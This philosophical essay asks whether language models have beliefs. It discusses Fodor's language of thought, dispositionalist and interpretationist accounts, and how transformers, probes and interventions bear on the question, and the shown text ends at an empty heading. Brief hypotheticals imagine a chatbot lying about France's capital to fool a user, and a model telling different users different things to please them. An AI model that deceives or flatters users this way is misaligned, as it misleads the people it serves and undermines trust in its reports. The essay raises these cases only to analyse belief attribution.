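# Whether machine belief requires sentence-like internal representation

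## What beliefs, propositions and vehicles are, and how a transformer encodes information

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude we have towards anything we take to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) stresses that most beliefs are ordinary, such as the belief that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that learn to predict text. Their success has led philosophers and computer scientists to argue over whether a machine can have beliefs of this ordinary kind.

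When asked which country Paris is in, a language model answers that it is in France. Views of belief differ on what must be true inside the model for it to believe this. On one influential view, it must hold something like a sentence in an inner code, with parts for Paris, France and the relation between them. The model itself holds long lists of numbers. Other views require less, and some set no condition on the model's internals at all.

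The answer "France" doesn't show which of these views is right, because a model can reach the same answer from different internal states. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compared several routes to the same prediction in nine models: reading a run of outcomes, reading a summary of them, reading a stated rate, or having a researcher write values directly into the network. In the smaller models, a summary counted for as much as a few dozen written-out observations, whether it reported 8 observations or 64. So even when a model gives the same answer on two occasions, the next piece of evidence may change its prediction by different amounts. Most philosophers take responsiveness to evidence to be part of what belief is, so these internal differences matter to the question of machine belief.

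### Propositions and attitudes

The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition in two languages, and a model that answers a question in German expresses the same proposition as one that gives the same answer in English. Belief is one of several attitudes toward a proposition. A person can also hope, doubt or fear that Paris is in France, or suppose it for the sake of argument.

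According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), most researchers distinguish belief from other attitudes by its role. Evidence typically produces a belief, which then serves as a fixed point in reasoning and disposes the believer to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true.

Researchers looking for propositional attitudes inside a machine need to identify both the proposition and the system's attitude toward it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a model in which the concepts of Paris and France are both active might represent that Paris is in France or that it isn't. The attitude can also be unclear, since a system that represents an earthquake might be recording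 that one has happened or aiming to cause one.

Philosophers disagree about what propositions are. On one account, a proposition is made up of concepts arranged much like the words in a sentence. On another, it is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and a set of worlds has no subject or predicate. A difficulty for the second account is that it treats "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" as the same proposition, because both are true in every possible world. But serious philosophers defend it, so although people report beliefs in sentences, we can't assume that what they believe has the grammar of those sentences, let alone that anything in their heads does.

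### Content and vehicle

A representation has a content, which is what it represents, and a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that represents it. The printed words "Paris is in France" are one vehicle. A map with a dot for Paris inside the border of France has the same content, but it has no mark that means "in" and represents that relation by the dot's position. Two vehicles with the same content can therefore have very different forms.

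Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers who study the insides of neural networks blur the distinction between vehicle and content with the word "feature". The word sometimes means a pattern of numbers in the network and sometimes the property in the world that the pattern stands for. Showing that a model represents facts about cities answers a question about content, but it leaves open whether the vehicle for such a fact has a separate part for the city.

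### Three claims that often travel together

One claim about belief is that it has propositional content. A second is that believing requires an internal state with that content. A third is that this state must have sentence-like parts, which combine by grammatical rules and on which reasoning can operate. Neither of the first two claims entails the next, but it is tempting to infer the third from the first because people can hardly report a belief without using a sentence.

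Dispositionalists accept the content and drop the required internal state. For Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, to believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as such a believer characteristically would: to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, to feel surprise on finding none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view with Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and settles down as an American tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head. It seems natural all the same to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, and a dispositionalist would go on saying so even if nothing in Rudolfo turned out to carry that content. (Schwitzgebel's list includes feelings, and it is less clear what a language model would need in order to meet that part of it.)

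In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied models only through their outputs. They took 500 cases in each of three domains, including the decision whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, and requested 16 different outputs on each case. They used some of a model's responses to infer a single number between 0 and 1, which they read as its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the responses they had held back. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked those responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to such models helps predict their responses in decisions of this sort. It does not show whether any internal state has the matching content, because the researchers calculated the number from the outputs.

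The step from an internal vehicle to a sentence-like one can also fail. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defines representationalism about belief as the view that to believe something is to have an internal vehicle with that content and the right causal powers. This definition doesn't require the vehicle to have a grammar. The vehicle could be map-like, or it could have no parts at all. For example, an organism could have one state that indicates that P is true and another that indicates that P and Q are both true, with no structure shared between the two states. Chalmers explicitly says that a system can have propositional attitudes without a language of thought, the inner code that the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed.

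Fodor accepted all three claims. He held that a believer has an inner sentence in the "belief box", a label for the role that makes the sentence a belief rather than, say, a desire. If researchers proved that no state in a certain model has sentence-like parts, a follower of Fodor would have reason to deny that the model believes anything. Someone who thinks of beliefs as maps would want to know what the model has instead, and a dispositionalist would keep studying how the model is disposed to behave.

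### Occurrent and standing belief

People still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they are asleep. Philosophers call this a standing, or dispositional, belief. It becomes occurrent when it is active, as when someone uses it to answer a quiz question. The word "dispositional" can mislead, because representationalists can accept standing beliefs as easily as dispositionalists can. Representationalists think of standing beliefs as stored representations that become occurrent when recalled.

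Chalmers maps the distinction onto two kinds of number in a neural network. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the network computes activations afresh for each input. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and standing attitudes in the weights. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, reaches the same mapping from how models recall facts. The association between Michael Jordan and basketball is stored in the weights even when the model is processing nothing about Jordan, and the right input triggers it.

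The mapping is natural, but Beckmann offers it as a suggestion for later work, and two things complicate it. First, when a user states a new fact in the prompt, the model can use it for the rest of the conversation even though no weights change. This seems to be more than a passing thought but less than a standing belief. Second, some beliefs were never stored. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets would immediately agree that there are fewer than 11. Representationalists usually call such a belief tacit and say that it follows easily from stored ones. A model may likewise derive an answer quickly, without having a separate entry for it in its weights.

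### How a transformer processes a sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this type of network for philosophers. A transformer first divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then computes a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, it adds one likely token to the text and repeats the process.

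The list of numbers at one layer and one token position is an activation vector. Layers change it by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the rule, which in simplified notation is:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately. Every step adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The design reserves no slot in it for a subject or a predicate, so if a model distinguishes the two, it must have learned to do so during training.

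Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the model computes a "query" vector and a "key" vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others by taking dot products, which means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. When the dot product is high, the other position contributes a large share of what attention adds to the current one. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can take in information from "class" this way.

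Beckmann traces an idealised example, the text "Michael Jordan plays", through both components. Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". An MLP there responds strongly to the combination, and its output weights add what training has associated with that person, such as playing basketball. Attention then carries this information to the last position, where it raises the probability of "basketball". The same steps could lead from "Paris" to "France", although real models spread such work over many components.

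### Directions, probes and interventions

To find a property in activation vectors, researchers often look for a direction, which *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes as a vector v whose dot product with the activations varies systematically with the property. Beckmann compares a direction to a slider that the layers can push up or down. The property might be the language of a text or, in work on "truth directions", whether a statement is true.

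This toy example uses vectors of two numbers, while real ones have thousands. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and a model's activation vector is (2, 1) after "The keys to the cabinet" and (−1, −2) after "The key to the cabinets". The dot products with v are 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 and −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2. If plural subjects generally give positive values and singular subjects negative ones, v is a direction for grammatical number.

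A probe is a small classifier that learns such a rule from examples. The researcher collects activation vectors for sentences with known subjects, fits the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. In an intervention, the researcher changes the vector, lets the model continue its computation and checks whether it still assigns "are" a higher probability than "is". For example, subtracting 2.0 times v from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with v is zero, midway between singular and plural.

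These two procedures supply different evidence. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as mutual information: knowing the internal state reduces uncertainty about the property. But a system can carry information that plays no part in what it does. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, which is irrelevant to finding one's way around the city. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. If erasing information about grammatical number makes the model get its verbs wrong but leaves other things intact, the model was relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing it impaired subject-verb agreement. Even a successful intervention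 may not identify every structure that represents a property. Researchers have found a direction that steers models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other structures, so far unidentified, may also represent refusal.

Beliefs can be false, so a state must be capable of error to count as one, and neither probing a model nor intervening on its vectors establishes this by itself. Millière and Buckner argue that one also needs a theory of what the state has the function of indicating, usually one that appeals to the training that shaped it. Suppose we have such a theory, and a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the vector toward singular corrects the verb, there is reason to think that the model misrepresented the subject and that this caused the mistake. The same test would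 apply to a model that put Paris in Italy, but the probe would have to identify a whole proposition rather than just distinguish singular from plural.

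## The case for beliefs as sentences in the head

On Fodor's view, someone who believes it is raining has a sentence in their head that means it is raining. The sentence is in an inner code, which philosophers often call Mentalese, not English or any other spoken language. Supporters mean this "quite literally", as Crane puts it in *The Language of Thought*. The idea is medieval, but the modern debate starts from Fodor's 1975 book, also called *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of perception, concept learning and decision-making all described computations over inner representations, and that anyone who accepted the theories should accept the representations too.

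### The belief box

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states Fodor's account of belief as a formula, which holds whatever sentence we put in place of "p":

X believes that p if and only if X believes* some mental representation S, and S means that p.

Believing* is a relation between a thinker and a representation S, in which the thinker uses S in the ways typical of belief, such as drawing conclusions from it. Nobody has a complete list of these uses, so philosophers follow Schiffer (1981) and say that someone who believes* S has S in their "belief box", which needn't be a place in the brain. The same sentence can also be in the "desire box". For example, "the match is off" might lead someone to make other plans for the afternoon if it is in their belief box, but to hope for rain if it is in their desire box.

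Field, another early defender of the view, saw that the formula divides the problem of belief in two. One task is to explain what it takes for S to be in the box. The other is to explain why S means what it does, and Field thought inner sentences made this task much easier. If something ties each inner word to the world, such as a causal connection, then rules of combination can fix the meaning of every sentence built from those words. Philosophers have since tried to explain this tie in several ways, all of which face serious problems. Field also didn't use propositions in his account, whereas Fodor accepted them, so one can accept a belief box without taking a view on what propositions are.

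Like representationalism in general, the formula doesn't require S to be a sentence, so Fodor added that complex representations have simpler ones as literal parts, and that their meaning depends on what the parts mean and how they are arranged. If I believe that it is raining and the match is off, my belief box holds a sentence that contains the same sentence I would have if I believed only that it is raining. Many philosophers think that propositions have parts too, but Fodor's claim is about the representations that express them. Some of the arguments for inner sentences support this claim much less than they support the formula.

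In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich (1983) imagined a tiny screen inside someone's head to explain what a sentence there would have to do. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, its sentences would have nothing to do with the person's beliefs. Even if it kept an accurate list of those beliefs, adding "there is an elephant in front of me" when an elephant came into view, this wouldn't be enough if a surgeon could remove the screen without changing anything the person thought or did. But suppose a device scanned the screen, found "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", and added "Sven loves pasta". If covering either of the first two lines stopped the third from appearing, and the sentences guided action in a similar way, Stich thought we could safely say that beliefs were relations to inner sentences.

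Covering a line of the screen is an intervention in the sense researchers use for neural networks. The accurate but idle screen is like a network in which a probe finds information the network never uses.

Sentences in the brain would not have to look like writing. Stich compares them to the sentences on the audiobook cassettes he played on his commute, which no one could detect by looking at the tape. He suggested that for a physical state to encode a sentence, words must at least map to types of state, and relations between words, such as one following another, must map to relations between states. He doubted that anyone could give a fully general account of encoding. Still, by this standard a transformer's lists of numbers could encode sentences as well as brain chemistry could.

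### An inference by form alone

Suppose that someone's belief box contains two sentences:

1. IT IS RAINING
2. IF IT IS RAINING THEN THE MATCH IS OFF

A mechanism searches the box for anything of the form IF A THEN B and finds sentence 2. It takes the part between IF and THEN and looks for a separate sentence of exactly the same shape, which it finds in sentence 1. It then copies the part after THEN and adds the copy to the box:

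3. THE MATCH IS OFF

The mechanism needs no information about rain or matches, and it would treat BLIP and IF BLIP THEN BLOP the same way. But because of what IF means, sentence 3 must be true if sentences 1 and 2 are. Fodor took this to explain how a physical thing can be rational, because it can move from truths to further truths by responding only to the shapes of its symbols. An earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), describes two developments behind this explanation. Modern logic showed that formal rules can capture most deductive reasoning, and Turing showed that a machine can carry out any process that such rules specify.

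Critics worry that this explanation gives meaning no role in the inference. If shape alone drives it, the fact that the thought is about rain seems not to matter. Some defenders of inner sentences reply that the meaning of a logical word such as IF can influence the computation.

In the match example, the mechanism has to separate IF from the two sentences it joins, but it can treat each of those sentences as an unbroken block. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, make the same point about inferring B from "A or B" and "not A", which would work even if A and B were maps. The inference about Sven needs more structure. The mechanism has to find ITALIAN in both premises and attach LOVES PASTA to SVEN, so the simple sentences need parts of their own.

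### Productivity and systematicity

People can think about things they have never thought about before, such as how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations each year, an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. They can also keep extending a thought, from "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter" to "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter's daughter" and so on. The argument from productivity starts from the premise that there is in principle no limit to the thoughts a person can have. Since a head is finite, it can't store them all in advance. The only known way to produce unlimited thoughts from finite resources is to combine parts by rules that can be reapplied to their own results, so thoughts must have parts.

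The premise that people can think infinitely many thoughts is about what they could think with unlimited memory and time. Since nobody will ever fully display that ability, a critic can decline to explain it.

The argument from systematicity avoids this difficulty. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought has JOHN, LOVES and MARY as parts, a thinker who has it already has everything needed for the second. The connection would be surprising if thoughts were like the sentences in a tourist's phrase book, from which someone can learn to order coffee in Turkish without learning to say anything else. Similarly, people who can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can do the same with other conjunctions, which makes sense if a single operation detaches one part from any sentence joined by AND. Fodor and Pylyshyn later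 used these observations to criticize neural networks.

Most of the evidence for systematicity comes from language. People who understand a sentence also understand its rearrangement, and on this argument, understanding a sentence means thinking the thought it expresses. This provides little evidence about infants or animals. Horgan and Tienson also doubt that inference is so systematic, since people break the rules of logic more often than one would expect of a mechanism that follows them rigidly. In their rival explanation for the systematicity of thought, creatures survive by keeping track of objects whose properties keep changing. A creature that needs to know which of two animals is chasing the other has to be able to represent both possibilities, whatever format it uses.

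Even if these arguments succeed, they show only that thoughts have parts that can recombine, and the parts of a map can do that too. The best reason to prefer sentences is that many beliefs are logically complex. Someone can believe that if Plácido Domingo does not sing, then either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or there will be no concert. No ordinary map has this content, because the negation of a map isn't a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps. This is a strong objection to the view that all beliefs are map-like, but a much weaker one to the view that some are, such as a belief about where the kitchen is. Fodor allowed for mental images alongside inner sentences.

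### One thing under two names

Stich gives the example of David, who believes that Bart is a spy. Bart is the president of Yale, but it doesn't follow that David believes that the president of Yale is a spy. The classic case involves Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. An astronomer who doesn't know that they are the same planet may believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is.

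Both beliefs would be about the same planet and attribute the same property to it, yet they lead to different inferences and behaviour, so something else must distinguish them. If beliefs are inner sentences, the obvious explanation is that the astronomer has two inner words, HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS, for the same planet. Rescorla (2023), in *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, reports that Fodor gave this answer in 1994.

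It is hard to say when two inner words are the same word. If sharing a denotation is enough, then HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS are one word, and the explanation fails. If every detail of a word's use matters, then no two people share a word, because no two people reason in exactly the same way. It then becomes hard to say that two astronomers have the same belief. One could count only a word's central uses, which works well enough for AND, but no one has found a principled way to decide which uses are central for SOFA. The argument also doesn't show that the inner representations are words. The astronomer needs two representations of one planet, but these could be two markers on a mental map.

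### Single beliefs as causes

When people explain what someone did, they pick out particular beliefs. For example, Sven comes to want a visa because he wants to visit New Zealand and believes he needs a visa to go there. His beliefs about pasta play no part in the explanation. Stich points out that such explanations fit general patterns. Whatever A and B are, people who want to do A and believe they must do B to do A tend to want to do B.

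The argument for inner sentences has three premises. Particular beliefs cause other particular mental states. Which states they cause often depends on the beliefs' logical form. A cause must have the features on which its effects depend. It follows that beliefs are separate internal states, each with a logical form. Stich offers this as the best explanation of the facts, and he notes that a defender of inner sentences needs only some central patterns of reasoning to work this way.

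The logical form may not belong to the vehicle, though. It certainly belongs to the English sentences we use to report beliefs, and may belong to the propositions those sentences express. But a system could have learned to go from these two thoughts of Sven's to this one desire without any internal state of the form "to do A, I must do B". To rule this out, we would have to check whether the same mechanism also produces the corresponding desire for other values of A and B. The first premise is also questionable, at least for neural networks, because when the same weights contribute to many different answers, there may be no separate state that counts as the belief about the visa.

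### Six properties of a language of thought

Early defenders often treated the language of thought as simply the view that mental representations have structure. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find this too loose, because images and maps have structure as well. They instead describe it by six properties.

| Property | What it requires | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for individuals and for their features | One can delete "square" from "That is a pink square object" and leave the rest. In a picture, the part that shows pink also shows the square. |
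| Role-filler independence | A role is the same whatever fills it, and a filler is the same in any role | "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" share the role of agent, and John is the same constituent in both. |
| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate applies to an argument to give something true or false | "John smokes" |
| Logical operators | Separate symbols stand for NOT, AND, OR and IF | The same NOT can negate any sentence. |
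| Inferential promiscuity | The system can use the representation in inference automatically, without help from natural language | Someone draws a simple conclusion without putting it into words. |
| Abstract conceptual content | Symbols can stand for categories without sensory detail | A symbol means "bottle" but specifies no shape or colour. |

Predicate-argument structure is the property that researchers could most easily attribute to a neural network by mistake. A very simple network might have one unit that is active when John smokes and inactive when he doesn't. That unit could express the whole proposition that John smokes, although it has no separate parts for John and smoking. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues therefore require the structure to be in the representation itself, not only in the proposition it expresses. Finding a direction in a network's activations that separates true statements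 from false ones would not establish this structure. Researchers would also need to find a part for John that reappears when the network represents that John is tall, and a part for smoking that reappears when it represents that Mary smokes.

None of the six properties is necessary for a language of thought, and other formats may have some of them. The central empirical claim is that the properties cluster, so a system with one is more likely to have the others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues think the properties would have evolved together because each adds to what abstract thought can express.

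The evidence for sentence-like representations includes object files, the representations that the visual system uses to track objects and store their features. People can forget whether a book was open or closed and still remember its colour, which suggests that object files have discrete constituents. People also sometimes attribute a feature of one object to another, as if the representation of the feature had moved unchanged to a new place. No one seems to have tested whether object files contain logical operators.

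Their evidence for logical operators comes from concept learning. In experiments by Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, adults learned made-up words from examples, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Models that classified new cases only by their similarity to earlier ones predicted people's answers poorly. Models with a full set of built-in connectives did better than those that had to build every connective from a single one, and adding quantifiers such as "all" and "some" improved the predictions further.

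The journal published about 30 commentaries alongside the article. In one of them, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argued that people don't behave as the theory predicts. In a nonlinguistic task, about 40 per cent of participants failed to learn to sort events by who acts and who is acted upon, and those who succeeded treated some agents as better examples than others. Children under about five have great difficulty with categories based on even simple logical rules. Lupyan also pointed out that the "wudsy" results came from adults and used shapes and colours that are easy to name, and that Piantadosi himself later argued that people could learn AND and OR. Other commentators accepted that sentence-like models are sometimes useful, but only as approximations to processes that don't fully meet the requirements.

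Lupyan's evidence seems stronger on logical operators than on roles such as agent. A person might represent agents consistently and still not notice that a set of events is sorted by agency. But if AND and OR were basic to all human thought, we would expect young children to find simple rules easier than they do.

Tests with infants and animals have not settled the matter, because success can often be explained in more than one way. In one common test, an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups and shows that one cup is empty. A subject who chooses the other cup might be reasoning "A or B, not A, so B", or might just be avoiding empty cups.

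The clustering claim is about evolved minds. If a language model had one of the six properties, we could expect it to have the others only if training on text had favoured the same combination. Studies of people and animals provide no evidence that it did.

### Dennett's chess program

In a 1977 review of Fodor's book, Dennett described a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented that the queen should come out early, so if the program did believe this, belief doesn't require an inner sentence.

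Fodor answered by distinguishing the representations a system manipulates from the rules by which it manipulates them. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces, but it can follow a rule without representing the rule. Fodor required a representation only when a thought plays a causal part as an episode in a mental process, a requirement he summed up as "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

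Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several ways a chess program could keep bringing its queen out early. It might consider its weakest pieces first and move the queen only when no other move was aggressive enough, which would happen too often in the opening, when few moves are aggressive. Its tactics might lead good opponents to force the queen out, so their play would be part of the cause. Or the programmer might have written an instruction to bring the queen out early. The program would then execute the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled.

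Cummins held that a belief must be available as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. An instruction that a program merely executes is neither, so he denied that the chess program believes it should move its queen early, although he agreed that the description is useful. A language model that always adds a warning to medical answers might likewise have no representation that it should.

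Dennett would not accept these conditions, because he thinks a description that predicts a system's behaviour well enough can be true of it without a matching representation. Fodor's reply saves his theory from the example, but the theory could still be refuted by a thought that played a causal part in someone's reasoning while nothing in that person represented its content.

### Beliefs that nobody has stored

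You probably believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter and that lions don't eat with knives and forks. But you probably didn't have either sentence in your belief box before you read it here. Such examples are endless, and a finite head can't have stored a sentence for each.

Fodor replied that his formula applies only to core cases, in which a belief is involved in a mental process. The belief about Jupiter has no such role until the question comes up, when the thinker forms a representation. Fodor was willing to depart from the ordinary use of "believe" because he wanted to identify states that a scientific psychology could use.

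The usual reply, that tacit beliefs follow easily from stored ones, stays closer to ordinary usage. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Lycan with a similar account. But it is hard to say what counts as following easily. If every logical consequence counted, anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe all its theorems, and, as Stich remarks, mathematics would be much easier. If only obvious consequences count, we need to decide whether someone who has never done the division believes that 13,652 divided by 4 is 3,413. The line will probably be vague, but so is the ordinary notion of belief, and I don't think this vagueness counts heavily against inner sentences.

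A more serious worry is that if so many beliefs can exist without a stored sentence, perhaps all of them can. Defenders of sentences in the head must then rely on the claim that stored beliefs cause things, which makes the argument from single beliefs as causes more important than it first appears.

### Regress objections

The inference about the match used a rule: given A and IF A THEN B, add B. Suppose a thinker could use this rule only if it were another sentence in the belief box. To apply that sentence to the sentences about rain, the thinker would need a second rule, which would also have to be in the box, and so on. The thinker would need infinitely many rules before drawing any conclusion.

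The standard answer is that at least some rules must be built into the way the system works. In a computer, too, the hardware has to carry out some operations without using a stored description of them. Fodor's distinction between rules and representations therefore answers both this objection and Dennett's. It also means a language model could reason with inner sentences even if the laws of logic were not written anywhere in it.

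Other regress objections concern where the inner language comes from. According to Fodor, children learn a word by testing hypotheses about what it means, and they frame those hypotheses in Mentalese. If they learned Mentalese in the same way, they would need yet another language to learn it in. Fodor replied that Mentalese is innate rather than learned. Innateness can't fully explain a language model's inner code, if it has one, because the model acquires it through training. But training adjusts the model's weights, which doesn't require the model to frame hypotheses in a language it already has.

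Critics also argue that if the inner language can be acquired, understood or meaningful without the help of another language, perhaps English can be too, which would make the inner language unnecessary. Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, reply that this would follow only if explaining natural language were the sole reason to believe in an inner language. Defenders also appeal to the productivity of thought and to mental processes that seem to manipulate parts of representations, and critics would have to defeat those arguments separately.

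## Accounts of belief that need no inner sentences

Philosophers who reject inner sentences disagree about what, if anything, should replace them. Dispositionalists and interpretationists base belief on what a system does or would do, and don't require its insides to take any particular form. Other philosophers think beliefs are inner representations, but allow these to be maps, models or patterns of activity. None of these accounts rules out belief in a language model just because its activations contain nothing sentence-like, but some set other conditions that the model may not meet.

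### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Most philosophers agree that believers tend to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. In 1984 Stalnaker defined belief as nothing more than this disposition. He defined desiring that P as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. In 1990 Marcus similarly defined belief as a disposition, given one's needs and circumstances, to act as if a certain state of affairs obtained. Neither definition mentions internal representations, and *AI Wellbeing* concludes that on such definitions even a simple program trained by rewards could have beliefs, if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals.

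It is hard to infer what a language model believes from its behavior without knowing what it wants. Suppose a chatbot writes that Lyon is the capital of France. It seems to believe this if it wants to inform the user, but it may well believe that the capital is Paris if it wants to fool the user. The answer alone fits both explanations. If the chatbot could also book trains and sent a courier to Paris with a letter for the French government, the second explanation would fit better.

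Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, adopted Ryle's idea that to believe something is to have certain dispositions, and he included dispositions to feel and infer as well as to act. On this account, a being with only some of the usual dispositions is a borderline believer. *AI Wellbeing* points out that a machine without experiences could then be at most a borderline believer, however well it reasoned. It objects that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could reply that we would know only that they were at least borderline believers.

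Schwitzgebel avoids representational vehicles because he thinks nobody knows enough about them. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind". One of his objections is the Problem of Causal Specification. Suppose Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She might be using a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there are several cold bottles in it, or that nobody drank the last ones this afternoon. If nine such details can each vary in ten ways, there are a billion candidate contents. A representationalist of Fodor's kind must say that some definite subset of them was active as she rose, whereas a dispositionalist can say that she believed there was beer in the fridge without specifying anything further. The problem would also arise for a language model. Researchers can record every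 activation, but they would still need a way to tell which of the billion contents the activations had.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against Dispositionalism*, reply that psychologists have found regularities in human belief that representations explain and dispositions do not. On their theory, beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are. Shevlin (2026), in *Three Frameworks for AI Mentality*, lists some of these generalisations: people acquire beliefs automatically, evidence against a belief causes discomfort that they are motivated to relieve, and beliefs tend to grow stronger over time if left alone. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that cognitive dispositions contribute less to Schwitzgebel's account than they seem to, because they are dispositions to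 enter other mental states, which on his view are themselves dispositions to act and feel.

A dispositionalist could add each regularity to the list of dispositions, including, for example, a disposition to feel uneasy when meeting contrary evidence. But this would only record the finding, while a stored representation could help explain it. The regularities are fairly good evidence that human beliefs involve representations, but weaker evidence that those representations are sentences, since a map could presumably also become more firmly fixed with time.

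### Belief as the best interpretation

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time, using only what she says and does. The interpreter must assume from the start that most of the speaker's beliefs are true and that they largely fit together. This is called the principle of charity. Davidson thought a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to learn about the speaker's beliefs. On Dennett's simpler test, a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent. To exclude thermometers, he also required that this treatment explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

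In 1974, Lewis asked how we could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers stresses that Lewis's interpreter may use facts about Karl's brain, while Davidson's may use only behaviour. For AI, Chalmers suggests starting from the computational facts: a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, plus relevant facts about its environment. An interpretationist who follows Lewis can therefore study a model's internal states without requiring them to have any particular form.

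Whichever facts the interpreter uses, the behaviour has to be orderly enough to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that producing text gives a model enough ways to act, since we would readily attribute beliefs to a person who could act only by writing. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as file systems, strengthen the case. They divide a goal into subgoals, write and test code in several files, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a certain file contains the error. On the other hand, its goals come from the user's prompt, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that agents typically start each session with no memory of the last. (Some now keep written memories.)

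Some see instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models, because a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's behaviour considerably. One response is to treat each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs, but this leaves the interpreter little behaviour from which to infer them. Another is to suppose that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells different users different things to achieve it, but then its statements are poor evidence of what it believes.

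Even with unlimited behavioural evidence, there might be no single best interpretation of a system. This worry goes back to Quine, and a 2026 conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, raises it against Chalmers's proposal for "thought logging". A thought logger would take a complete description of an AI system and list its attitudes over time. But if incompatible sets of beliefs and desires make equally good sense of the system, there is no unique list to recover, and the log will partly reflect its builders' choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify much stricter constraints on interpretation.

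Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This is reassuring when two interpretations describe the same facts in different terms, but less so when the chatbot that names Lyon is honestly mistaken on one interpretation and lying on the other. Lewis's version has an advantage here, because internal evidence could favour one interpretation. If the model had a state that normally tracks which city is the capital, and that state indicated Paris while the model wrote "Lyon", the interpretation that it is lying would look better. Chalmers notes that theories based only on how a system uses its states often leave content indeterminate, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information about what causes the states.

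### Maps, models and vectors

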